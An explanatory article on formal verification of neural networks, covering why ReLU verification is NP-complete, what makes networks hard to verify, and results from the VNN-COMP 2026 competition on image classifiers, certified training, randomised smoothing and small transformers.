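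In April 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning guidance. EASA asks developers, among other things, to put a limit on how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than in training, and to verify the network against its requirements. Christensen and colleagues argue that a safety net meets both objectives because it makes no errors on the grid. This is their own reading of the guidance, and it depends on accepting the grid as the full range of inputs.

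As of 2026, EASA was still consulting on Issue 03, which extends the guidance to artificial intelligence in general. The US Federal Aviation Administration had also issued initial guidance, and a joint European and American working group was still preparing a dedicated standard, AS6983.

Conventional certification methods have worked for some less critical uses of machine learning. Christensen and colleagues cite a system that recognises runway signs, at assurance level C, where A is the most demanding. They judge these methods insufficient above level C and call for methods designed specifically for AI.

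## Why does verification get harder as networks grow?

The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and 300 ReLUs each, and the best verifiers now prove or disprove most of their properties in a few seconds. A classifier for 32-by-32-pixel colour images has 3,072 inputs and often tens of thousands of ReLUs, and verifiers have yet to settle many of its properties.

Part of the reason is a theorem, stated by Katz and colleagues in the Reluplex paper, that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The yes-or-no question here is whether a property has a counterexample. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if a computer can also quickly translate every other problem in NP into it. Nobody knows a method that solves an NP-complete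 problem quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

### A logical formula written as a network

The proof translates 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", each with three variables or their negations. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. If networks can encode every such formula, a verifier that was fast on all networks could also solve 3-SAT quickly, and therefore every problem in NP.

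Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. For the clause "a or b or c", one neuron computes a penalty:

ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

The penalty is 1 if all three variables are 0, and 0 if at least one of them is 1. If the clause contains "not c", then 1 − c replaces c.

The difficulty is that an input region can limit each variable to the range from 0 to 1, but not to exactly 0 or 1. It therefore allows fractions such as a = b = c = ⅓, which gives no penalty although no variable is true. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude fractions by adding neurons that compute ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a tiny ε, and requiring the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that every x from 0 to 1 meets this requirement, so it excludes no fractions.

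Because of this mistake, the network can indicate a solution to a formula that has none. One such formula combines all eight clauses that three variables can form, from "a or b or c" to "not a or not b or not c". Every assignment of true or false to the variables violates exactly one clause, so the formula has no solution. But if all three variables are ½, the terms of every clause add up to 1.5, no clause incurs a penalty, and the faulty network's output indicates a solution.

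Sälzer and Lange's repair uses the distance of x from ½, which two ReLUs can compute:

d(x) = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½)

Between 0 and 1, this distance reaches its maximum of ½ only at the two ends. For the single clause "a or b or c", the whole network is

y = d(a) + d(b) + d(c) − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

The network has three inputs, one hidden layer of seven ReLUs, and one output, y. The inputs' distances from 0.5 add up to at most 1.5, and the penalty subtracted from that sum is never negative, so y reaches 1.5 only if every input is 0 or 1 and the clause is satisfied.

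| a, b, c | Sum of distances | Penalty | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9, 0, 0 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

Encoding a Boolean formula with n variables and m clauses as a network takes 2n + m ReLUs. The network's output y stays below n/2 for all inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the formula has no solution, and any counterexample to this property is a solution to the formula.

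The theorem also requires a short certificate for every "yes" answer. Katz and colleagues proposed using the counterexample as the certificate, but did not show that its input values can be written with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange use the state of each ReLU, active or inactive. Once these states are fixed, only linear constraints remain, and a computer can check those quickly. The theorem is therefore still true, although both halves of its original proof had gaps.

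### What follows from the theorem

No known method is fast on every network and every property. Sälzer and Lange prove that verification stays as hard when the network has only one hidden layer and one output, or when all its weights and constants come from three values, one negative, one zero and one positive.

The theorem also makes it likely that some properties that hold need longer proofs than properties that fail. Every property that fails has a short certificate, but no known form of proof is always short for properties that hold, and most computer scientists expect that some of these have no short proof. This may be part of the reason Marabou's certificates for the collision-avoidance networks are long, averaging 13,000 closed branches, though shorter proofs of the same properties could exist.

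The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not imply that any particular trained network is hard to verify. The networks in its proof encode formulas instead of fitting data, and they need one input for every variable, so the hard cases have more inputs as the formulas gain variables. In a network with five inputs, a layer of n neurons can cut each linear piece into at most roughly n⁵ smaller ones, so six layers produce at most about n³⁰ pieces. Doubling the width could multiply that limit by a billion, which makes it useless in practice, but the limit still grows only as a fixed power of n. The theorem therefore does not apply to collision-avoidance networks that only get wider.

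Even networks that encode formulas can be easy to verify when they are small. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built the SAT ReLU benchmark, which has known answers, from random formulas with 2 to 100 variables and one to five clauses per variable. Like Sälzer and Lange's networks, his have one hidden layer of 2n + m ReLUs, but they use one output for the clauses and another to reject fractions.

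Ladner and colleagues report that four tools at VNN-COMP 2026 settled all 100 instances, with a time limit averaging about 100 seconds per instance. NNV found all 50 counterexamples but completed none of the 50 proofs, while PyRAT found all 50 and proved 39. These results fit the asymmetry between finding a counterexample and proving that none exists, but they do not test the worst case, since ordinary SAT solvers solve random 100-variable formulas in well under a second.

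### The neurons that matter

If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, verification is no longer NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange point out that it then takes only polynomial time in the network's size, however many inputs and weights there are. With k ReLUs, a verifier has to check at most 2ᵏ combinations of ReLU states, each of which is a linear problem.

Only unstable neurons count towards k, since a verifier never has to split the others. In an example from *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 need branching, will probably be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need it. In the worst case, the verifier has to check 2¹⁰⁰ combinations for the first network and 2²⁰⁰ for the second.

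How many neurons are unstable depends on the input region as well as on the network. Suppose each input may differ by up to δ from its value at a given point. A neuron in the first layer, with weighted sum s at that point, can then take any sum between

s − δ·Σ|w| and s + δ·Σ|w|

where Σ|w| adds up the sizes of its weights. If s is 0.3 and the sizes add up to 2, the sum lies between 0.1 and 0.5 for δ = 0.1, and the neuron is always active. For δ = 0.2 the sum lies between −0.1 and 0.7, and the neuron is unstable.

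Suppose a layer has 1,000 such neurons whose sums at the point are spread evenly between −1 and 1. About 200 are unstable for δ = 0.1 and about 400 for δ = 0.2. Doubling the distance squares the number of combinations, from 2²⁰⁰ to 2⁴⁰⁰, without any change to the network. These numbers are upper limits on the work, because a verifier rules out most combinations without checking them one by one. Still, the increase helps explain why Reluplex took six seconds for one small box and four hours for a larger one around the same point.

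### More inputs

Splitting each input's range in half produces 2⁵ = 32 boxes for the five-input collision-avoidance networks, but 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, for a 32 by 32 image with three colour values per pixel.

When a network has many inputs, splitting only a few of them would achieve very little. If a neuron gives equal weight to all its inputs, halving the range of one narrows the neuron's range by 10% when there are five inputs, but by only 0.016% when there are 3,072. *PREMAP* (2024), which describes a method for approximating the set of inputs that lead to a given output, reports that problems with many inputs required splitting neurons instead in its experiments.

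Additional inputs also make more neurons unstable. Designers usually start training with weights of a typical size proportional to 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs, so that the weighted sums do not grow with d. The absolute values of a neuron's weights then add up to a total proportional to √d. This total is about 25 times as large with 3,072 inputs as with five, so changing every input by the same δ can move a neuron's sum about 25 times as far. Training changes the weights, so the factor is only a rough guide, but it suggests why a barely visible change to each pixel may leave a large share of an image classifier's neurons unstable.

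### More layers, and the memory they need

A verifier calculates each layer's bounds from those of the layer before, so errors can build up. Suppose it uses basic intervals, and two values a and b each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes a + b and a − b, and the next computes half the sum and half the difference of those results, which gives back a and b. Suppose also that constants added along the way keep every ReLU active, so that the ReLUs change nothing. The verifier calculates that a + b and a − b lie between −2 and 2, and then that the recovered a and b do too, which is double their true range. After 20 such layers, or ten pairs, the calculated range is 1,024 times as wide as the true one.

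CROWN avoids this error because it substitutes one layer's formulas into the next, and the extra terms cancel. Its own errors come from unstable neurons and can also spread. Suppose the true range of a neuron's sum is 0.1 to 2, so the neuron is always active and needs no relaxation. If errors in earlier layers widen the calculated limits by 0.2 on each side, the limits become −0.1 and 2.2. The verifier must then treat the neuron as unstable, and the straight line above its ReLU adds an error of up to 0.096, which widens the limits in the next layer.

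As CROWN substitutes backward from a layer to bound it, it stores one coefficient for each pairing of a neuron in that layer with a neuron in the earlier layer it has reached. Two layers of 50 neurons need 2,500 coefficients, or 10 KB of memory. A convolutional layer that produces 64 values at each position in a 32-by-32 grid has 65,536 neurons, and two such layers need 4.3 billion coefficients, or about 17 GB, for a single region. Most tools at VNN-COMP 2026 ran on a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory.

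Programs can reduce memory use by skipping stable neurons, processing a layer in parts, or using the fact that a convolutional neuron depends on only a small patch of the picture. But memory still limits how many regions a graphics processor can handle at once. David Shriver, for example, made Agate process fewer regions at a time on benchmarks with large networks.

### The limit of relaxing neurons one at a time

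Better limits on each neuron cannot remove all the looseness. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The graph of a ReLU is not convex when its corner lies inside the input range, and the smallest convex set that contains the graph is the triangle described earlier. Therefore, no convex relaxation that uses only one neuron's sum and output can be tighter than the triangle.

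Two neurons are enough to show what this costs. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let

r₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), r₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The true maximum of r₁ + r₂ is 2. If both neurons are active, the total is 2x₁, and if only one is, the total is that neuron's sum, which is at most 2. Each sum ranges from −2 to 2, so the triangle allows an output of up to 1 plus half the sum. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, each neuron's output can therefore reach 1.5, for a total of 3. The triangles allow a combination of values that the real neurons never produce, and no choice of slopes can exclude it.

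In 2019 Hadi Salman and colleagues named this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They used a lot of computation to solve the best relaxation of this kind exactly for a range of image classifiers. The exact solutions closed little of the gap between the robustness that faster verifiers could prove and the upper limit on robustness set by known attacks.

A verifier can get past the barrier by branching, but the branches multiply. Proving that r₁ + r₂ stays below 2.5 takes three branches, one where r₁ is inactive and two where r₁ is active and r₂ is either active or inactive. Now suppose a network adds up ten such pairs, each with its own two inputs, and the verifier must prove that the total stays below 20.5. Any branch that leaves one pair unresolved allows a total of 21, so the proof needs 3¹⁰ = 59,049 branches. With 20 pairs and a limit of 40.5, it needs about 3.5 billion. A person could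 prove either limit by examining one pair, so the exponential growth comes from the method rather than the problem.

Extra constraints, the cutting planes mentioned earlier, can replace these branches. Since x₁ is at most 1, r₁ is at most 1 + x₂ and r₂ is at most 1 − x₂. Adding these gives r₁ + r₂ ≤ 2, which is the exact maximum. Cutting planes work because they use the separate inputs, or several neurons together, while the triangle uses only one neuron's sum. For ten pairs, 20 of these constraints replace 59,049 branches.

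Even the best joint relaxation of one layer can fail in the next. Let r₁ = ReLU(x) and r₂ = ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, and let a second layer compute

y = r₁ − ReLU(r₁ − r₂)

Since r₁ − r₂ equals x, y is always 0. The first layer can output the pairs (r₁, r₂) = (1, 0) and (0, 1), but not (½, ½), because at least one of r₁ and r₂ is always zero. Any convex set that contains the first two pairs also contains (½, ½), where y would be ½. A convex relaxation of the first layer alone therefore cannot prove that y stays below 0.4. Proving this requires a constraint that connects the two layers, in this case that r₁ never exceeds the output of the second layer's ReLU.

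The number of possible cutting planes is enormous, so finding useful ones takes time that the verifier could spend on branching. α,β-CROWN uses two methods to find them, one of which derives them from its own branch-and-bound search. Ladner and colleagues compare whole tools and do not isolate what cutting planes contribute. Vibecheck's developers do not list cutting planes among its methods, and it finished less than 3% behind α,β-CROWN. Cutting planes may therefore matter less on these benchmarks than fast branching, although Vibecheck also calls Gurobi, which adds its own.

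### The same function, made harder to verify

ReluSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that more of its neurons are unstable but its outputs stay the same. Networks that compute the same function can therefore differ in how hard they are to verify.

A simple rewrite of this kind, not necessarily the one the tool uses, shows why it works. Suppose a neuron's sum s lies between 1 and 3 on the input region, so the neuron is always active. For every value of s,

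ReLU(s) = ReLU(2 + ReLU(s − 2) − ReLU(2 − s))

The two new inner neurons both switch at s = 2, in the middle of the range, so both are unstable. At s = 2, the true result is still 2, but the straight-line limits on these neurons now allow anything from 1.5 to 2.5. Replacing a neuron that needed no relaxation with these two has introduced error and created two neurons that the verifier may have to split.

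The benchmark at VNN-COMP 2026 has 120 instances, some original and some rewritten. Li and Nguyen took the originals from four earlier benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, and allowed three times as long for the rewritten ones.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 96 | 24 | 100% |
| Vibecheck | 96 | 24 | 100% |
| NeuralSAT | 84 | 24 | 90% |
| PyRAT | 70 | 24 | 78% |
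| NNV | 51 | 6 | 48% |
| SuperSimple | 28 | 24 | 43% |

Every tool in the table except NNV found all 24 counterexamples, so most of the differences between tools are in the proofs. This would be expected if the rewriting mainly makes proofs harder, since extra neurons that leave a network's outputs unchanged have little effect on a search that simply runs the network. But Ladner and colleagues do not report results for the original and rewritten instances separately, so the table does not show how much harder the rewriting made the instances. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) describes work of this kind as making existing benchmarks harder without changing the correct answers.

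### Why parameter count is a poor guide

The largest networks at VNN-COMP 2026 were not the hardest to verify, so the number of parameters does not determine difficulty. The table compares four benchmarks on which α,β-CROWN settled every instance, so the number of properties that hold is known.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Properties that hold | Proved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | 68 | 0 |
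| ACAS Xu | 13,305 | 5 | 139 | 139 |
| TLL Verify Bench | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 15 |

PyRAT, which placed third, proved most of the properties of the largest network, VGGNet16, but none of those of the smallest, LSNC-ReLU. The LSNC-ReLU properties concern the stability of a controller for a simulated quadrotor drone, and only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of them. Time limits explain part of the difference, since they averaged about 27 seconds per instance for LSNC-ReLU and 20 minutes for VGGNet16. But PyRAT usually proved property 1 in under two seconds for the collision-avoidance networks, which have 48 times as many parameters as the LSNC-ReLU network.

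The TLL networks have only two inputs, so splitting the input region takes little computation even when a network has millions of parameters. Many of those parameters are zero because James Ferlez, who created the benchmark, converted the networks from a more compact form.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* proposes describing each instance by a "Difficulty Profile". Its generator produces networks whose robustness can be proved in advance, and it can adjust different sources of difficulty separately.

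The difficulty of verifying VGGNet16, an image classifier, depends heavily on how much of the input may change. Some of its properties allow changes to a single pixel, and others to all 150,528 input values. Each neuron in the first layer takes input from a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, so changing one pixel affects at most 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons. The rest keep their exact values, so the verifier does not have to relax or split them.

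## What has been proved about image classifiers?

The properties of VGGNet16 all describe changes to the pixels of one particular picture, as do most proofs about image classifiers. Each input of a collision-avoidance network is a physical quantity, so limits on its five inputs can describe a set of encounters, such as all those with an intruder close on the left. A single pixel value has no such meaning, and nobody knows how to describe "every picture of a stop sign" by limits on pixels.

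Boxes fail even for much simpler sets. For example, one picture might show a black digit 1 on white paper, and a second might show the same digit moved sideways by its own width. The smallest box that contains both pictures lets every pixel under either digit be black or white, so it also contains a blank picture and a picture of the number 11. It would be wrong to require the answer "1" throughout this box, and a solver would find counterexamples even if the network classified every picture correctly.

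### Boxes around one picture

Researchers therefore mostly try to prove local robustness, which means that the class stays the same when every pixel value changes by at most a small radius. They usually write the radius in 255ths because ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A radius of 8/255 lets each stored value rise or fall by up to 8.

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value can change by up to eight steps in either direction, it has up to 17 possible settings, which allows up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ pictures. A proof covers all of them, which no test could. But this set usually excludes the same picture shifted sideways by one pixel, because the shift changes some values at sharp edges by far more than eight steps.

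For one benchmark at VNN-COMP 2026, Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan trained three networks to sort German traffic signs into 43 classes. They paired three test pictures per network with five radii, presumably 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, which gave 45 properties. No tool proved any of them, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36.

The order of the results suggests that the instances are numbered by picture and then by radius. If so, all nine pictures have a counterexample at a radius of 5 and eight have one at a radius of 3, but α,β-CROWN found one for only a single picture at a radius of 1. Two of the networks classify more than 95% of the German test pictures correctly, so high accuracy on ordinary pictures does not protect against small changes. However, these networks are unusual in using a function that jumps between −1 and 1 instead of the ReLU, and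 only three tools settled any instance.

### From pixels back to physical quantities

A property about camera movement is closer to what a robot's designer wants to know. The MetaRoom benchmark contains 100 such properties for networks that recognise 20 kinds of indoor object. The benchmark uses a dense cloud of points measured in a room to calculate what the camera would see from every position within a small range. The lowest and highest values of each pixel over that range form a box.

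α,β-CROWN proved 93 of these properties and found counterexamples for 6. The networks have 466,000 to 7.4 million parameters and 5,376 inputs. But the movements are minute. Ladner and colleagues give as examples a shift of 0.01 millimetres and a turn of 0.00025 degrees. Covering one centimetre of movement would take about 500 boxes of that size side by side. The boxes are also loose, because the camera's position is a single number but the box lets all 5,376 pixel values vary independently. A counterexample may be a picture that the camera could not produce from any position.

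In 2021 Sydney Katz and colleagues studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera pictures. To describe its inputs in physical terms, they used a generative model, a network trained to produce pictures. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent everything else that changes the picture. Feeding the generator's picture into the controller gives one large network with four inputs, and a range for each input again describes a set of physical situations.

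The LinearizeNN benchmark uses this combined network, which has 203,000 parameters. The benchmark's properties require the steering output to stay close to a simple linear formula within each small region. Nine of the thirteen tools settled all 60 instances, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to the other, probably partly because the network has only four inputs.

These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. If it never produces images with a wet taxiway or a low sun, the proofs don't cover those conditions. The generator may also produce an image that doesn't match its inputs. The cGAN benchmark tests for this with a generator that produces an image of a road with a vehicle at a specified distance, and a second network that estimates the distance from the image. The property to prove is that the estimate stays close to the specified distance.

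α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 cGAN properties and found counterexamples for 12. In more than half of the tested regions, then, at least one picture gets an estimate outside the permitted range. Either network could be at fault, and the results do not separate the two. Until someone does, a proof about "a vehicle 20 metres ahead" is really about the pictures that the generator draws when its distance input is 20.

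A generator can also describe a distortion of one fixed picture. In the distribution-shift benchmark, a generator slants a handwritten digit, and a classifier must still recognise it. Slanting moves edges, so giving each pixel a separate range describes it badly. The whole network has 792 inputs, but 784 are the fixed pixels of the original digit, so apparently only eight vary. Six tools settled all 72 instances, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for 8.

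### The larger classifiers of 2026

The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on four benchmarks of photograph classifiers at VNN-COMP 2026. CIFAR-100 contains small colour photographs in 100 classes, and TinyImageNet contains slightly larger ones in 200. The vision transformers classify photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
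|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The radius is 1/255 for the vision transformers, but Ladner and colleagues do not state it for the other three. They describe the TinyImageNet pictures as 64 by 64 pixels, which would give 12,288 inputs. The figure of 9,408 would fit pictures cropped to 56 by 56.

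α,β-CROWN settled 160 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances (80%), compared with all 186 instances for the collision-avoidance networks. Vibecheck settled 158 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances and 178 of the 200 TinyImageNet instances. All of its TinyImageNet proofs took less than 40 seconds, although the limit was 100 seconds, so it would probably settle few of the remaining 22 with a somewhat longer limit.

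These shares differ from certified accuracy, which is the share of all test pictures that a network both classifies correctly and provably keeps in the same class. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude every picture for which plain CROWN could prove robustness, so SuperSimple, which tries only CROWN and α-CROWN, proved nothing on either. The benchmark makers do not say how many pictures they removed, so the certified accuracy cannot be calculated from the results. For the transformers, they removed both the easy proofs and the known counterexamples.

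The networks were also unusual in how they were trained. Their developers report using CROWN while training the CIFAR-100 networks, which should make those networks easier to verify than a classifier trained only for accuracy. The developers trained both transformers on images altered by an adversarial attack.

The competition also includes an object detector, a simplified version of the YOLO network. A detector proposes many boxes around possible objects rather than assigning the image one class, so the property requires at least one box to keep identifying the same object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 instances. But the detector could satisfy this property while reporting several objects that are not there.

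### What the VGGNet16 proofs cover

VGGNet16 classifies 224-by-224-pixel photographs from ImageNet, a large collection often used to compare image classifiers. Each of its 18 properties allows changes to some randomly chosen pixels of one photograph. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, taking 9 to 26 seconds for each of the first fifteen and 1,051 to 1,103 seconds for each of the last three. Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each.

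Sources disagree about how much of the image may change. Ladner and colleagues report a range from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) gives a maximum of just over 95,000 values, because the program that read the properties could not handle changes to all the values. The benchmark still has "2022" in its name, so the 18 properties may be the original ones. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, so at least one of its proofs allows 95,000 or more values to change, whichever maximum is correct.

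Neither account specifies how far each value may change. That limit matters as much as the number of values that may change, because few ReLUs are unstable when the changes are small enough.

Earlier work on networks of this size considered far fewer ways for the picture to change. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes experiments on an ImageNet classifier with 138,357,544 parameters, in which the method manipulated 20,000 dimensions. In *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020), the input sets for VGG16 and its larger relative VGG19 had the form

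picture = original + (l + δ)·(difference between the attacked picture and the original)

Here l is fixed and only δ varies, so each set is a short line segment. *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports that calculating the effect of changing one pixel took about 25 seconds on VGG16 and about 2 seconds on a CIFAR-10 network. That method searched for counterexamples, so its times are not directly comparable with proof times.

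Four tools have proved properties of a network with 138 million parameters, so the common claim that formal verifiers cannot handle large image classifiers is out of date if it refers to parameter count. However, no tool at VNN-COMP 2026 proved a network of that size robust at a stated radius such as 8/255. A better verifier would not change this for a classifier trained only for accuracy, because the property is usually false. At that radius, an attack can change the class of almost any picture such a classifier gets right.

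### Certified training and its price

To get proofs at such radii, researchers train the network differently. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the correct class scores poorly on the training pictures. Certified training also uses bound propagation to calculate, for each training picture, the lowest score the correct class could get anywhere in the box and the highest score each other class could get. It then reduces the loss for these worst-case scores.

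Suppose the correct class scores 5 on a picture and its closest rival scores 3. Basic intervals give the correct class a score between 4 and 6 over the whole box, and the rival a score between 1 and 5. The ordinary loss is already low because the correct class leads by 2. But in the worst case the intervals allow, the correct class scores 4 and the rival scores 5, so the loss for the worst-case scores is high and training continues.

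Training can narrow these intervals by making the weights smaller. It can also move the neurons' sums away from zero, so that fewer ReLUs are unstable. Both changes make a later proof easier but restrict what the network can compute. Smaller weights make the network less sensitive to harmless pixel changes, but also to the details that distinguish a cat from a dog.

Reducing only the worst-case loss restricts the network more than necessary, because basic intervals overstate the danger. MTL-IBP, the method behind the competition's certified-training benchmark, therefore mixes two losses:

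loss = (1 − λ)·(loss on a picture altered by an attack) + λ·(loss for the interval limits)

With λ = 0, this is ordinary training against attacks. A larger λ makes the network easier to verify but usually less accurate.

Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks in this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. The last column below is the number of correctly classified pictures minus the proofs and timeouts. This should equal the number of pictures for which α,β-CROWN found a counterexample.

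| Pictures and radius | Network | Classified correctly | Proved robust | Timed out | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 10.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 10.76% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 20.36% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 21.82% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 11.04% |
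| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 9.53% |

At a radius of 8/255, the networks classify about 57% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and about 35% are proved to stay in the right class under every change within that radius. Classifiers trained only for accuracy get more than 95% of the unaltered pictures right, so training for provable robustness lowers accuracy by nearly 40 percentage points. The loss is far smaller at 2/255, but the proofs then cover only changes that are hardly visible.

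The limits of the verifier can distort such a comparison, as they do for the two networks for 2/255. The wide network classifies more pictures correctly and has slightly fewer counterexamples, but its certified accuracy is almost six percentage points lower because more of its properties timed out. If every property that timed out holds, the wide network is robust on 74.6% of the pictures and the narrow one on 72.6%. A designer who chose by certified accuracy might therefore pick the less robust network because its robustness is easier to prove.

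The networks trained for a radius of 8/255 have the largest boxes but the fewest timeouts. Training for a larger radius probably forces more neurons into a fixed state, which more than offsets the added difficulty of verifying a larger box.

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 reached the 1,000-second time limit without an answer, using about 35 days of computing time in total. Kaulen argues that better training has limited practical value if nobody can prove the resulting guarantees with a reasonable amount of computation.

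The competition used ten pictures per network, 60 in all, and deliberately included 18 that had timed out before. The time limit averaged six minutes. α,β-CROWN proved 27 of the properties and found counterexamples for 11. Vibecheck proved 22 and also found 11 counterexamples. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples but proved none of the properties.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works for much larger classifiers because it does not analyse the network. It builds a new classifier that makes many noisy copies of the picture, runs the original network on each copy and returns the most common class. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and is drawn independently for each pixel value.

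The noisy copies of two similar pictures are largely interchangeable, so the share of copies in each class cannot change abruptly from one picture to the next. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter turned this into an exact guarantee in 2019. If the most common class has a probability of at least p, and p is more than a half, the new classifier returns that class for every picture within a distance of

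R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. If the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies as a stop sign, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and with σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.32.

This radius is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.5 allows one value to change by half its range if the others stay fixed. If all 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph change equally, each can move by only 0.0013, about a third of the 1/255 step between adjacent pixel levels. The radius would need to be 1.52 to cover the box in which every value may move by one full step. Certified accuracies for the two kinds of region are therefore not comparable.

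Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test pictures at a radius of 0.5. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by placing a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures, in front of an existing classifier. They retrained neither network. No verifier based on bound propagation has certified close to these percentages on ImageNet.

The guarantee is weaker than a proof because p has to be estimated from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture and a confidence of 99.9%, so up to one certificate in a thousand could be wrong. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 copies the same label, this establishes only that p is at least 0.99993 at that confidence, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. A larger σ extends the radius but also hides more of the picture, so accuracy falls.

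The certificate also applies only to the new classifier. If a designer puts the original network into a car because one run is faster than thousands, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Transformers and language models

A transformer compares parts of its input using attention, an operation that multiplies values the network has computed. The transformer is therefore not piecewise linear, and fixing the state of every neuron no longer leaves a linear problem. Suppose two values x and y each lie between −1 and 1. When both are 0, their product is 0, but the tightest convex relaxation of the product allows any value from −1 to 1. The verifier has to split the ranges of x and y to get tighter bounds.

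The vision transformers at VNN-COMP 2026 were kept small and simplified to make proofs possible. They have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and they classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. In place of layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity calculated from the current input, they use batch normalisation, which uses fixed numbers after training and is therefore linear. At a radius of 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties. ACT reported proofs for all 200, but those that no other tool matched remain unconfirmed. Some of the cGAN networks also contain transformers, but those networks have only five inputs.

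The smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, has 124 million parameters, about 1,600 times as many as the larger of these two classifiers. None of the benchmarks Ladner and colleagues describe includes a language model of this kind.

In September 2026, Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen of the NeuralSAT team published a preprint with Thanh Le called *ZonoGPT: Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models*. An abstract domain is a kind of set, such as a zonotope, that a verifier can pass through a network. The title states an aim, which the competition did not test. NeuralSAT itself proved 63 of the 200 transformer properties.

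According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV3, the latest version of the Vanderbilt verifier, can also handle graph networks, video classifiers, fairness properties and small changes to a network's weights. But NNV settled none of the 200 transformer instances in the competition, and its Python successor, n2v, proved 20.

The benchmark that comes closest to language is safeNLP. One of its two networks has to recognise when a person asks a chatbot whether it is human, and the other concerns medical questions. To build a property, Marco Casadio and colleagues proceeded as follows:

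1. Take a sentence and produce variations with the same meaning, by changing characters, replacing words or having a language model rephrase it.
2. Convert every variation into a list of 30 numbers, using a language network called Sentence-BERT.
3. Draw the smallest box that contains all these lists.
4. Ask the verifier to prove that a small classifier gives the same answer throughout the box.

The classifier has 128 hidden neurons and about 4,200 parameters. The property fails for 662 of the 1,080 boxes. The proof does not cover Sentence-BERT, which could map some other rephrasing to a point outside the box. The boxes also have the same defect as the one around the two pictures of a 1. They contain points that may not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 failures may be impossible to trigger by typing.
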